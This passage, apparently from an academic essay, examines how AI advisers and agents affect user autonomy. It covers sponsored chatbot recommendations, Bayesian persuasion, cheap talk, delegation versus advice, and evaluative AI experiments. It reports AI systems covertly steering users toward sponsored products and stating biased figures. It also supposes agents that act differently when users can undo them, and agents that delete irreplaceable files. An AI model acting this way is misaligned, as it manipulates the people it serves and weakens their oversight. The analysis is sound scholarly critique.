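A system can also steer users through the questions it asks. Asking a runner about pain gave the app information it lacked, but a designer can choose questions for other reasons. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a shopping assistant asks about an attribute on which a sponsored product excels. The user answers truthfully but never gets to mention something she cares about more. The final recommender has no information about the sponsorship and follows her answers faithfully, yet it may still pick a worse product for her. Because the demonstration uses simulated users, it shows that such steering is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

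A conversation can combine several of these means. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, but everyone was free to pick another book. With the search engine, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. With the chatbot, 61.2% did, and the vast majority didn't notice that it was promoting anything. The stakes were low, however, and people with a firm view about a treatment or a job may be harder to persuade.

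### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

This influence ranges from ordinary persuasion to something much more troubling. Susser and colleagues distinguish four kinds of influence by how each affects the person's own decision-making.

| Kind of influence | How it works | With the running app |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Offers reasons or incentives that the person can weigh | The app points out that B has a quarter of A's injury risk |
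| Coercion | Leaves the person only one acceptable option | An employer threatens to fire staff who don't follow B |
| Nudging | Arranges the choice to change behaviour while every option stays open | B comes first in the list |
| Manipulation | Influences the decision in a way the person doesn't notice or understand | The app pushes A when her data suggest overconfidence, and hides why |

Nudging and manipulation overlap. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. A nutrition label is not hidden and exploits no such weakness. Minnesota's message that 90% of its citizens pay their taxes is a harder case. The message was true, but people may not have realised that it was meant to work through their tendency to conform.

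A coerced person knows what is happening and could explain afterwards why she gave in, while a manipulated person acts on someone else's plan and believes the decision is wholly her own. Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who loves martinis but agrees that she shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, she can see what they are doing and resist or give in. If other friends, who want her to stay sober, instead post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she'll see them, and she decides not to drink, they have manipulated her even though she thinks her decision is right.

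Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too vague a test of manipulation, because nobody knows every influence on a decision. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually sound, and that manipulation undermines those assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic warning can guess that health officials want her to quit. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers, her guess would be wrong. Likewise, a runner assumes that the app ranks programmes by how well they suit her. If a shoe company has secretly paid for the top place, the app's makers are manipulating her even if every figure on the screen is true.

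In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that the damage to autonomy is deeper than any financial loss. Their account explains why hidden sponsorship is objectionable even when the sponsored product is good. But they count hidden influence as manipulation only when someone intends it, so their definition misses much of the control at issue here. Under that definition, a developer who forgets to count injuries manipulates nobody, although the omission sends novices to programme A. Software trained to increase sign-ups might learn to push A on certain evenings without anyone planning it. Susser and colleagues partly cover this case by criticising any practice that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people.

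### Steering people who know the rule

An adviser can gain a great deal of control over even perfectly rational users without hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, and the same arithmetic applies to an adviser who recommends a choice to a user.

Suppose a training programme suits 30% of an app's users, but no user can tell in advance whether it suits her. Joining an unsuitable programme is as bad as missing a suitable one, so each user joins only if the programme is at least 50% likely to suit her. The app's makers can tell whom it suits, and they profit whenever anyone joins. Nobody would join without advice, and only the suited 30% would join if the advice were honest.

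The makers do better by recommending the programme to every user it suits and to three sevenths of the rest. Three sevenths of 70% is another 30%, so 60% of users get the recommendation, and the programme suits half of them. A user who gets it can work out that the programme is exactly 50% likely to suit her, so she joins.

| Out of 100 users | No advice | Honest advice | The makers' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
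| Suited users who join | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Unsuited users who join | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Users who make the right choice | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The rule still works if the makers publish it. Users make the right choice 70% of the time, the same as with no advice, but twice as many join as would with honest advice. The 40 users who get no recommendation learn for certain that the programme is wrong for them, but would have stayed out anyway.

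Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that any such scheme for releasing information can take the form of a recommended action that the receiver always follows. Rational users can therefore follow every recommendation while the adviser takes the whole benefit.

The user is at a disadvantage because the makers set the rule before she responds to it. If she could commit in advance to joining only when the programme was at least 75% likely to suit her, they could recommend it to at most 40 users in a hundred, 30 of them suited, and 90 of the hundred would choose correctly. She can't make that commitment alone, because once she gets a recommendation that is 50% likely to be right, she has no reason to reject it. A regulator could make it for everyone by requiring that the programme suit at least 75% of the people who are recommended it.

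The result assumes that the adviser sticks to the rule and that users know it. Software makes sticking to a rule fairly easy, since the same code can serve everyone. But users seldom know the rule, which can leave them worse off. If they all believed every recommendation was honest, the makers could recommend the programme to all 100, and all 100 would join.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) argues that the model fits chatbots poorly because users can't verify that a chatbot follows a fixed rule. The researchers used an older theory of "cheap talk", meaning messages that anyone can send freely and nobody can check. They showed each of eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and told it that it would score better if a reader's guess of the number was slightly too high. The theory predicts that such an adviser will name only a broad range.

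The models instead tended to state the number plus their bias, such as 0.62 for a true value of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it, but one who takes the figure at face value accepts the estimate the adviser wants her to have. Telling the models to maximise their own score made almost no difference. But when the prompt revealed how many ranges the theory called for, the reasoning models stated a correct range in between 20% and 99% of their messages. A designer could therefore prompt these models to exert a subtler influence than they do by default.

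### When refusing has a price

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, recommendations change only what people believe. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a model in which a recommendation also makes being wrong worse for someone who refused it.

Consider a doctor deciding whether to order a test. Suppose a needless test costs 1 unit and a missed illness costs 9. She should order the test if the chance of illness is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose a system recommends the test. If she skips it and the patient turns out to be ill, she also faces a lawsuit for ignoring the advice, which costs her another 10 units. The threshold becomes

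$$p = \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2 + \Delta} = \frac{1}{1 + 9 + 10} = 5\%$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of a needless test, $c_2$ the cost of a missed illness and $\Delta$ the extra cost of missing it against advice. If she puts the risk at 7% after taking the recommendation into account, she would skip the test on medical grounds. She orders it because of $\Delta$.

As $\Delta$ rises, she follows the recommendation more often and her own knowledge of the patient affects the decision less. Her knowledge therefore becomes a weaker reason to leave the choice to her. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation, however well designed, leads to worse decisions than none. They propose that the system return "don't know" when its confidence is low, so that she can use her own judgement without penalty. They also show that a good adviser should usually recommend the distorting option,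 here the test, less often than a baseline system would.

A runner won't be sued for ignoring an app, but McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same effect from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If she refuses the cautious programme and tears a muscle, the injury may feel worse than if she had never seen the recommendation. Their model doesn't measure the size of the effect, although they cite a study of bail decisions in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

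### The objection that all advice influences

Human advisers do most of these things too. A coach decides which programmes to mention and when, and may know a runner's weaknesses better than any app. Every list has to put something first. Yeung acknowledges that people always choose from a limited set of options that other people have helped to shape. Reducing someone's options doesn't necessarily wrong them, as when somebody takes the last seat at a bar before another customer arrives.

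The experiment with e-books doesn't refute this objection, because it compared a chatbot with a search engine, and a bookseller on commission might have sold just as many sponsored books. People also sometimes want an expert to have real authority. A patient who follows her surgeon's advice has handed over much of the decision, and doing so is often sensible.

Susser and colleagues reply that online manipulation uses detailed information about individuals to target them, and that someone identifiable profits from it. These features distinguish it from the general influence of culture, but not from the influence of a car salesman who has known his customer for years.

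Yeung's point about scale is stronger. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas one change to Facebook's software can affect millions of people. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to test whether emotions spread. Runners misled by a bad coach can compare themselves with runners at other clubs. They have fewer unaffected people to compare themselves with when the bad advice comes from an app, because an app that gives injuries the wrong weight misleads all its users in the same direction.

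The objection refutes the claim that any influence takes the choice away from the user, but it doesn't show that all influence is equally acceptable.

### Tests of legitimate influence

Critics and defenders of these systems judge a recommendation's influence mainly by whether the adviser disclosed it, whether the user would endorse it on reflection, and whose interest it serves. These three tests lead to different conclusions in some of the cases above.

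| Case | Disclosed? | Endorsed on reflection? | In the user's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cafeteria puts fruit first and displays a sign explaining why | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Friends secretly post articles to keep a woman from drinking | No | The result, but perhaps not the method | Yes |
| An app publishes the three-sevenths rule | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot hides that it is promoting sponsored books | No | Probably not | Only by luck |

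Yeung uses a cafeteria sign as her example of disclosure. The sign warns customers, who can eat elsewhere if they object, but it may also weaken the nudge. She then imagines notices for a Facebook feed designed to sway votes. A notice that the feed serves the company's commercial success would be too vague. One stating that it favours Facebook's preferred candidates would be specific enough, but hardly anyone would read it. By one estimate, reading the privacy policies of all the sites a person visits would take 244 hours a year.

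A notice may not help even when people see it. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The three-sevenths rule shows the limits of disclosure more clearly, since users know everything about the rule and still gain nothing from the advice.

Disclosure probably works better when it gives people something to do. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the bias towards sponsored products, except harmful ones, in all twelve language models it tested. The study measured the models' recommendations, not people's choices, and users have to know that the request is worth making.

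Endorsement on reflection is closest to what autonomy means, because it depends on whether the user would accept how she reached her decision if she understood it. It also lets her judge the result separately from the method, as the woman who avoided the martini might. A designer could test for it by telling some users how the app selected their advice and asking whether they want that changed. But people's answers shift with context. Yeung reports that defaults and similar cues easily change people's privacy behavior, and long use of a system may change the values they would judge it by.

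A test of whose interest the advice serves does not rely on the user's own view, but advice given with good intentions can still fail it. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) consider a chatbot whose training rewards advice that seems helpful during the conversation. Such a chatbot may overemphasise a product's surprising features because they make its advice more convincing. The paper gives an example in which a rational user gains nothing from such a system, even though everything it tells her is accurate. It suggests that judging satisfaction only after people have acted might avoid the problem.

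A commercial interest doesn't prove that advice is bad either, since a sponsored product is sometimes the best one. An auditor could test the sponsorship's effect by running the system with and without it and comparing the recommendations. The comparison would have to cover the whole conversation, because a sponsor can influence which questions the system asks without changing the final ranking.

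## The case for letting the system act

A runner who accepts every recommendation gains little control from the "accept" button, but she still has to read the screen and press it. Supporters of delegation conclude that she would often be better off letting the app enrol her and using the time to run.

People already delegate to advisers whose interests differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investors who leave decisions to a financial adviser because his competence is worth more to them than the fees they would rather not pay. In the paper's account, whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its goals match the user's, and its "reach", meaning the actions open to it. Software that compares 400 hotels in a minute can find a room that a person with half an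 hour would miss. But greater reach can take an agent into situations its user would never have faced, such as a high-stakes automated negotiation.

Their main result limits the case for delegation. Someone willing to delegate every kind of decision needs an agent whose goals match hers almost perfectly. If she delegates only one kind, such as booking hotels, delegation can make sense even when the agent's goals differ considerably from hers.

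### What deciding costs

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) models the time and attention that a decision takes. For example, a person asked to donate to a charity knows roughly how effective charities are in general, but would have to read this one's accounts to learn how effective it is. She can decide without reading them, read them first, or let an AI decide. The AI has the facts about the charity, but it is biased and does not account for her personal tastes. She should delegate if the expected loss from the AI's choice is smaller than both the loss from deciding without reading and the combined loss from the time and attention spent reading and the error she would still make afterwards.

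To make that comparison she has to predict how the AI will choose, and people seem to be bad at this. In a study by He and colleagues, participants made choices about risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategic games, then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to expect the model to choose as they had, and those with more experience of such systems predicted no better.

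GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues think the habit of projecting one's own choices onto the system may last longer. They also show that improving an AI can leave people worse off if they misjudge it. Suppose a person with average tastes loses 3 units by deciding for herself and the square of the AI's bias by delegating, but she perceives only half of that bias. If the bias is 4, she would lose 16 by delegating. She expects to lose only 4, but that is still more than 3, so she sensibly decides for herself. If the developer reduces the bias to 3, she expects to lose 2.25 by delegating, so she delegates and loses 9 instead of 3.

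Another drawback of leaving the choice to users is that they sometimes reject good advice. If Sunstein's car buyer cares only about money, turning down the more efficient car costs him $7,200 over ten years. An agent with authority to buy the car would have saved him that money.

### Delegation as an exercise of autonomy

Acemoglu objects to agents because he thinks people learn and find purpose by deciding. But a person also governs her life by choosing which decisions to make herself, and nobody has time to make all of them. In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks when anyone can be justified in subjecting their will to another's. He developed his answer, the "service conception", mainly for governments and laws. It is roughly that people should defer when doing so makes them act better on the reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, separates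 three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How a running app could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal justification | She acts better on her own reasons by following the authority than by judging for herself | Its programmes injure her more often than the ones she picks |
| Dependence | The authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to her | A shoe company's payments affect which programme it chooses |
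| Independence | In this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself | It decides whether she should leave her job to run full-time |

Raz holds that a legitimate directive gives a person both a reason to follow it and a reason not to act on the considerations against it. Delegation saves effort in the same way. A runner who reconsiders her programme every morning saves no time and brings back the errors she hoped to avoid. Raz was writing about commands, and an agent that books a hotel doesn't command anyone, so his test applies to it only by analogy. The test becomes whether the user has good reason not to reopen each decision.

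The independence condition excludes decisions in which choosing for oneself matters in itself. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. An agent might predict perfectly whom a woman would marry, but if it sent the proposal, the commitment would hardly be hers. Subject matter is only a rough guide to which decisions these are. Most people could delegate ordering printer paper but not choosing a present for their spouse, even if both come from the same shop. A runner may let an app set her weekly mileage and still want to decide herself whether to run a marathon.

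Agreeing to an app's terms does little to satisfy the test. Raz allows consent to justify an authority only when the authority almost qualifies without it.

Kirby asks whether the test also requires the person to reliably believe that the authority meets the other three conditions. Kirby finds passages in Raz that support each answer, but argues that without this requirement Raz can't claim that deferring preserves self-reliance, because the person's own judgement has to pick out the authority. This argument seems right for AI agents. If a user delegates to a system because she wrongly assumes it shares her taste for risk, she may still get a good result, but her judgement didn't produce it. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that such mistakes are common.

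### Comparing advice with delegation

Even where a decision passes Raz's test, a user might do better to hear the system's advice and then choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a biased adviser can credibly tell someone. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares taking such advice with handing the decision to the adviser. In *The Economics of Advice*, Ottaviani (2000) works through a simple case with financial advisers in mind.

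Suppose a woman has to decide what share of her savings to put into a fund, from 0 to 1. The right share, $x$, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, so without advice she would choose 0.5. If she invests $a$, her loss is $(a-x)^2$, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser knows $x$ exactly but earns commission, so it aims to have her invest $x+b$. Both know the bias $b$. The advice is cheap talk, so she can't check it, and she can't bind herself in advance to follow it.

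If she delegates, the adviser invests $x+b$ every time and she loses $b^2$. With a bias of 0.1, that is 0.010.

If she keeps the choice, she can't rely on an exact figure from the adviser. If she believed it, the adviser would add 0.1, and if she subtracted 0.1 to correct for that, it would add more. Crawford and Sobel prove that such an adviser can credibly report only which of a few ranges $x$ falls in. With a bias of 0.1, the most it can credibly report is whether $x$ is below or above 0.3, and she responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is at 0.3 because an adviser who sees $x=0.3$ aims for 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by lying. A boundary at 0.5 would fail because the midpoints would be 0.25 and 0.75, and an adviser who saw 0.45 would aim for 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would report the upper range.

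Within a range of width $w$, the average squared error is $w^2/12$, and $x$ falls in that range with probability $w$. Her expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{0.3^3 + 0.7^3}{12} \approx 0.031$$

This loss is three times the loss from delegating. Delegation gives her a slightly wrong answer based on everything the adviser knows, while strategic advice leaves out most of that knowledge.

With a bias of 0.3, the adviser can't credibly tell her anything, because each range has to be $4b$ wider than the one below it. Here $4b$ is 1.2, which is more than the whole scale. She therefore invests 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083. She would lose 0.090 by delegating, so she should keep the choice.

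| Adviser's bias | Keep the choice, strategic advice | Delegate | Keep the choice, honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | **0.010** | 0 |
| 0.3 | **0.083** | 0.090 | 0 |

Delegation is better than strategic advice up to a bias of about 0.29. Dessein finds more generally that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the person's uncertainty.

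The result depends on the adviser getting its information without effort or expense. When research takes either, *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011) finds that advice often beats delegation, which is best only for a narrow band of moderate biases. One reason is that a user who keeps the choice can threaten to ignore an adviser that hasn't done enough research. Another, from Deimen and Szalay (2017), is that an expert who will make the decision learns what is best for himself, whereas one who has to persuade somebody else may have to learn things that are useful to both. A company that pays for its agent's computing time has a similar temptation to cut the research short, or to direct it toward options that earn the company commissions.

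### If the adviser is honest

The loss of 0.031 arises because the adviser reports whatever serves its own aim. If the system were trained to report $x$ truthfully, the user could choose the right share and lose nothing, even with a bias of 0.3. The bias would harm her only if the system made the choice itself. In this model, honesty training therefore removes the main reason to delegate and makes keeping the choice the better option at any bias.

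Honesty has to cover omissions as well as lies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Crawford and Sobel's with an older approach in which advisers can withhold information but not lie. A user who knows the app has an injury figure can treat its omission as a warning, but most users don't know what an app has left out.

Even a dishonest adviser may reveal more than the one in Crawford and Sobel's model. For example, the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested tended to add their bias to the true number. Ottaviani shows why an adviser might do this deliberately when some of its users take advice literally. If half of its users take advice literally and its bias is 0.1, it can report $x+0.2$ to everyone. Sophisticated users subtract 0.2 and lose nothing, while trusting users lose 0.04, four times what they would have lost by delegating.

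Honest advice takes time to read, and people can ignore it. Suppose the woman disregards an honest adviser at random and invests 0.5 instead, losing 0.083 on average each time. If she does this more than 12% of the time, she would be better off delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.1. The same is true if the effort of reading the advice is equivalent to a loss of more than 0.010. When systems are honest, the case for delegation is that it saves attention and prevents people from rejecting good advice. This case is strongest for frequent decisions with low stakes.

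### Irreversible harm, stale consent and taking a decision back

A low average loss can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an agent does 1,000 chores on someone's computer, saving her two minutes on each, or about 33 hours in all, but once deletes the only copy of her family photographs. She would probably give up the 33 hours to get them back. People delete photographs by mistake too, so the comparison should be with her own error rate. But a person who deletes the wrong folder often notices before starting on the next one, while an agent may empty ten in the same time.

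Consent can also become outdated. Suppose the investor authorises an agent in January, has a child in June and then wants to take less risk, so that the right share for her is 0.1 lower in every case. An agent with a bias of 0.1 that hasn't been updated now overshoots by 0.2, and her loss rises from 0.010 to 0.040. If she had kept the choice, she would have lowered her own investment after hearing the advice, and her loss would have stayed at 0.031. On Raz's test, an authorisation that was justified in January may no longer be justified in June, so somebody has to notice when her circumstances change.

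Taking the decision back can be difficult by then. After a year of automatic management she may not know what she owns or why, and a landlord or an airline may already be relying on commitments the agent made for her.

In the model, delegation beats strategic advice only if the person in charge leaves the agent's decision alone. When an agent with a bias of 0.1 invests 0.6, she can work out that the right share was 0.5. If she corrected it every time, the agent would start choosing amounts that reveal less, and her loss would return to the 0.031 of strategic advice. Dessein similarly finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

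An undo button doesn't have this drawback if the software behaves the same way whether or not the user can press it, as most ordinary software does. An agent trained to minimise corrections might behave differently depending on whether the user can undo its actions.

### Arrangements between advice and full delegation

Limiting what the agent may do can be better than either keeping the choice or handing it over completely. In Ottaviani's example, the best limit for the investor is $1-b$, where $b$ is the agent's bias. With a bias of 0.3, the agent may invest at most 0.7, and her expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.083 if she keeps the choice and 0.090 if she delegates without a limit. The agent reaches the limit whenever the right share is above 0.4, and those shares average 0.7, so the limit is a good guess in those cases. With a bias of 0.1, the limit reduces her expected loss only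 slightly, from 0.010 to 0.009.

When an agent buys several things, a limit on the total may work better than a limit on each. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) studies an agent whose bias affects two choices. In its main example, separate limits would leave a strongly biased agent no discretion, and the best restriction is a single budget that the agent can divide as it chooses. An agent that overspends equally on flights and hotels may still be good at judging how to divide the money between them. With a smaller bias, a simple budget is no longer the best rule.

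These calculations assume that the user knows the direction and size of the bias. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how a designer who can't tell whether an AI is trying to help or harm can bound the damage by restricting the AI's information and discretion.

With a standing instruction, the user sets a rule once and the agent applies it, for example by booking any train under £60 that arrives before nine. Immorlica and colleagues call a similar arrangement a sign-off policy, and imagine software that may reject some job applicants without asking the employer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies the idea to shopping. A user can sign an instruction to buy concert tickets under a set price limit as soon as they go on sale, and the agent can then pay while she is asleep.

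Instructions can produce bad results when users try to outsmart the agent. Immorlica and colleagues describe a user who states her goals to an AI that searches for options on her behalf but also avoids certain results its designer dislikes. This gives her a reason to misstate her goals to compensate. If she is travelling to a conference and thinks an AI travel agent favours expensive hotels, she might tell it that she cares only about price. This works if she knows roughly which hotels have rooms, but otherwise she may end up twenty miles from the conference.

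Requiring approval only for irreversible steps most directly addresses the problem of the deleted photographs. If 20 of the 1,000 chores involve deleting something and each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends less than four minutes on approvals and keeps nearly all of the 33 hours. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the system asked for permission before consequential actions such as purchases. Claude Code lets users list which commands it may run freely, which need approval and which it may never run.

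Someone still has to decide which steps are irreversible, which is difficult partly because some steps can be undone only for a limited time. A payment may be refundable for a day, and a deleted file may be recoverable until the backup expires. A designer who classifies steps one at a time would also miss cases like the Canadian government's ticketing example, where the harm came from another program's response to the agent's drafts.

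## The case for helping people reason instead of recommending

Handing a decision to an agent saves the user the work of thinking about it. Some researchers want users to keep doing that work, but with better help. They think the problem with prescriptive AI is that it presents a conclusion, because people tend to focus on that conclusion, whether they accept or reject it, and neglect the alternatives.

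Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, and for and against any alternative you raise, but never tells you which to choose. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but Miller thinks most decision-support software resembles him.

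### Evidence for and against each option

Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI" and illustrates it with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. The software highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a kind of skin cancer. She sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against it. She can then examine melanoma in the same way, and she makes the diagnosis herself.

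The running app could work like this too.

| Step | Recommendation with an explanation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The app recommends A | The app removes clearly unsuitable programmes and lists the rest |
| Choosing what to examine | The app explains its own choice | The runner picks a programme to examine |
| Evidence | Reasons for A and against the others | Reasons for and against whichever programme she picked |
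| If she has doubts about A | She can refuse it, but gets little help with B | She turns to B and gets the same kind of evidence |
| Ending | She accepts or refuses A | She chooses a programme |

Miller describes the usual kind of explanation as persuasion because it gives only the reasons for the software's answer. His design draws on research into how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best trainees jumped to a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

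Evaluative AI still makes part of the choice. If the software wrongly removes a diagnosis from the list, a doctor is unlikely to examine it. The prototype therefore belongs at levels 2 to 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, along with ordinary recommendations.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that gives each fact a "weight of evidence":

$$w = \log P(E \text{ if } H \text{ is true}) - \log P(E \text{ if } H \text{ is false})$$

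Here $H$ is a hypothesis, $E$ is one fact, and $w$ is its weight. The weight is positive if the fact is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the facts are independent under each hypothesis, adding their weights to the log of the starting odds gives the log of the new odds.

Suppose the hypothesis is that programme A will injure a certain runner. The starting risk is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Her knee aches, which is three times as common among runners whom A injures as among the rest, so this fact has a weight of log 3, or about +1.1. She has also been running for five years, which is half as common among the injured, so this fact has a weight of log ½, or about −0.7. Her odds become ¼ × 3 × ½ = ⅜, which is a risk of 27%. An evaluative app would show her both facts and their weights and let her consider whether her knee is really that bad.

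This evidence helps her judge the risk of an injury, but she also has to decide how many minutes an injury is worth. Miller counts help with such value judgments as a feature of good decision support and concedes that evaluative AI doesn't provide it. This is a serious gap for personal choices, which often depend more on values than on facts.

### Questions instead of a verdict

A Socratic assistant might fill that gap. It is named after Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues questions people until they notice what their own views imply. The assistant could ask the runner whether she would still want programme A if an injury made her miss the race, and then whether her answer would change for a race she cared less about.

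Giubilini and Savulescu's moral adviser also questions its user, but it then applies her principles for her and reports the result. A Socratic assistant would let her apply them herself, because people often find out what they think of a principle only when they try to apply it. A shopper who says that only price matters may change her mind when she has to choose between two boxes of eggs.

Koon (2025) argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that all tools for reasoning should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that the AI contributes to the user's thinking and the user draws the conclusion. Koon objects to systems that "recommend and defend" because their explanations mostly concern how the AI reached its answer, which may not help users reach their own. Koon also expects people to feel more regret after a bad outcome if they can't justify their choice.

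Koon gives the example of asking ChatGPT to apply basic critical-thinking techniques to a news article. The model points out possible fallacies and biases without telling the reader whether the article is true. People who learn to reason in a classroom often fail to use those skills on a real problem, and a language model could help them while they work on one.

### Tests of evidence without a recommendation

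The first tests of evaluative AI predate its use with modern chatbots. Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, with help from a simple statistical model. The researchers chose twelve houses so that the model was wrong about six of them.

| What people saw | Followed the model when it was wrong | Departed from it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
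| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Showing people evidence on every option greatly reduced over-reliance and somewhat increased under-reliance. People took no longer than they did with a recommendation. Showing only the evidence for the answer, without the answer itself, worked badly, apparently because people couldn't tell which price the evidence supported.

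Replacing the recommendation with evidence on every option prevented at most 21 errors for every 100 wrong answers from the model, and caused about 7 for every 100 right answers. If people behaved the same way with other models, this change would reduce errors overall only when the model was wrong at least 24% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it would prevent at most 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and cause about 63.

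People also followed misleading evidence, even without a recommendation. One house was expensive, but the evidence pointed towards a medium price, and all the participants chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024) got less encouraging results in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. 375 people estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on twenty facts such as age and education. Some worked alone, and others got a recommendation, evidence, or both. A fifth group had two buttons that opened the evidence for and against, the design closest to Miller's idea of leaving the user in control.

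The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People with the buttons spent about 52 seconds on each estimate, compared with 41 for people who got a recommendation alone. Only 63% of the people with the buttons opened the evidence in every round. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of about three of the strangers' characteristics, while those with the buttons mentioned 1.6. The evidence may have replaced some of the thinking it was supposed to encourage.

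### Recommender, analyser and devil's advocate

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles an AI could play. The 140 participants sorted twenty short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people do correctly about 80% of the time without help. Everyone gave a first answer, saw the AI's contribution and then gave a final answer.

As a recommender, the AI named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted such words for every category and marked two categories as likely. As a devil's advocate, it showed only evidence against the participant's first answer, even if it agreed with that answer, and suggested another category to consider. Three of the six groups had an AI that was right 90% of the time, and the other three had one that was right 65% of the time. The researchers told participants how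 accurate their AI was.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Highest with the recommender | Highest with the analyser, though its lead over the recommender could be chance |
| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Lower with the analyser and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

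The pattern fits the estimate from the house-price experiment. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time should recommend, while one that is wrong 35% of the time may do better setting out the evidence. But Ma and colleagues had only about 23 people in each group. The more accurate AI also made just two mistakes in twenty items, so the over-reliance findings for the groups that used it rest on very few decisions.

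Participants with the less accurate AI felt freest to decide for themselves when it acted as an analyser. Participants at both accuracy levels were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate. Ma and colleagues suggest that a system could switch roles from one decision to the next, recommending when it is confident and analysing when it isn't.

None of the three roles involved asking questions. Danry and colleagues (2023), whom Ma and colleagues cite, tested an AI that phrased its explanations as questions. People spotted flawed reasoning better with these questions than with ordinary explanations.

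### Making people think before they see advice

A designer can also keep the recommendation and delay it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this, which they call "cognitive forcing". One made people give their own answer before they saw the advice, then let them revise that answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked for it.

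The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. The advice came from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its advice straight away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People in the three delayed designs followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so wrong advice did a lot of harm even when it was delayed.

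Across all the questions, delaying the advice did not improve performance, and users rated the delayed designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would probably choose one that was worse for catching errors.

The people who benefited were mainly those who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". Among them, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. The drop among the others, from 50% to 37%, could be due to chance. But those who benefited most were also the ones who trusted and liked the delayed designs less than immediate advice.

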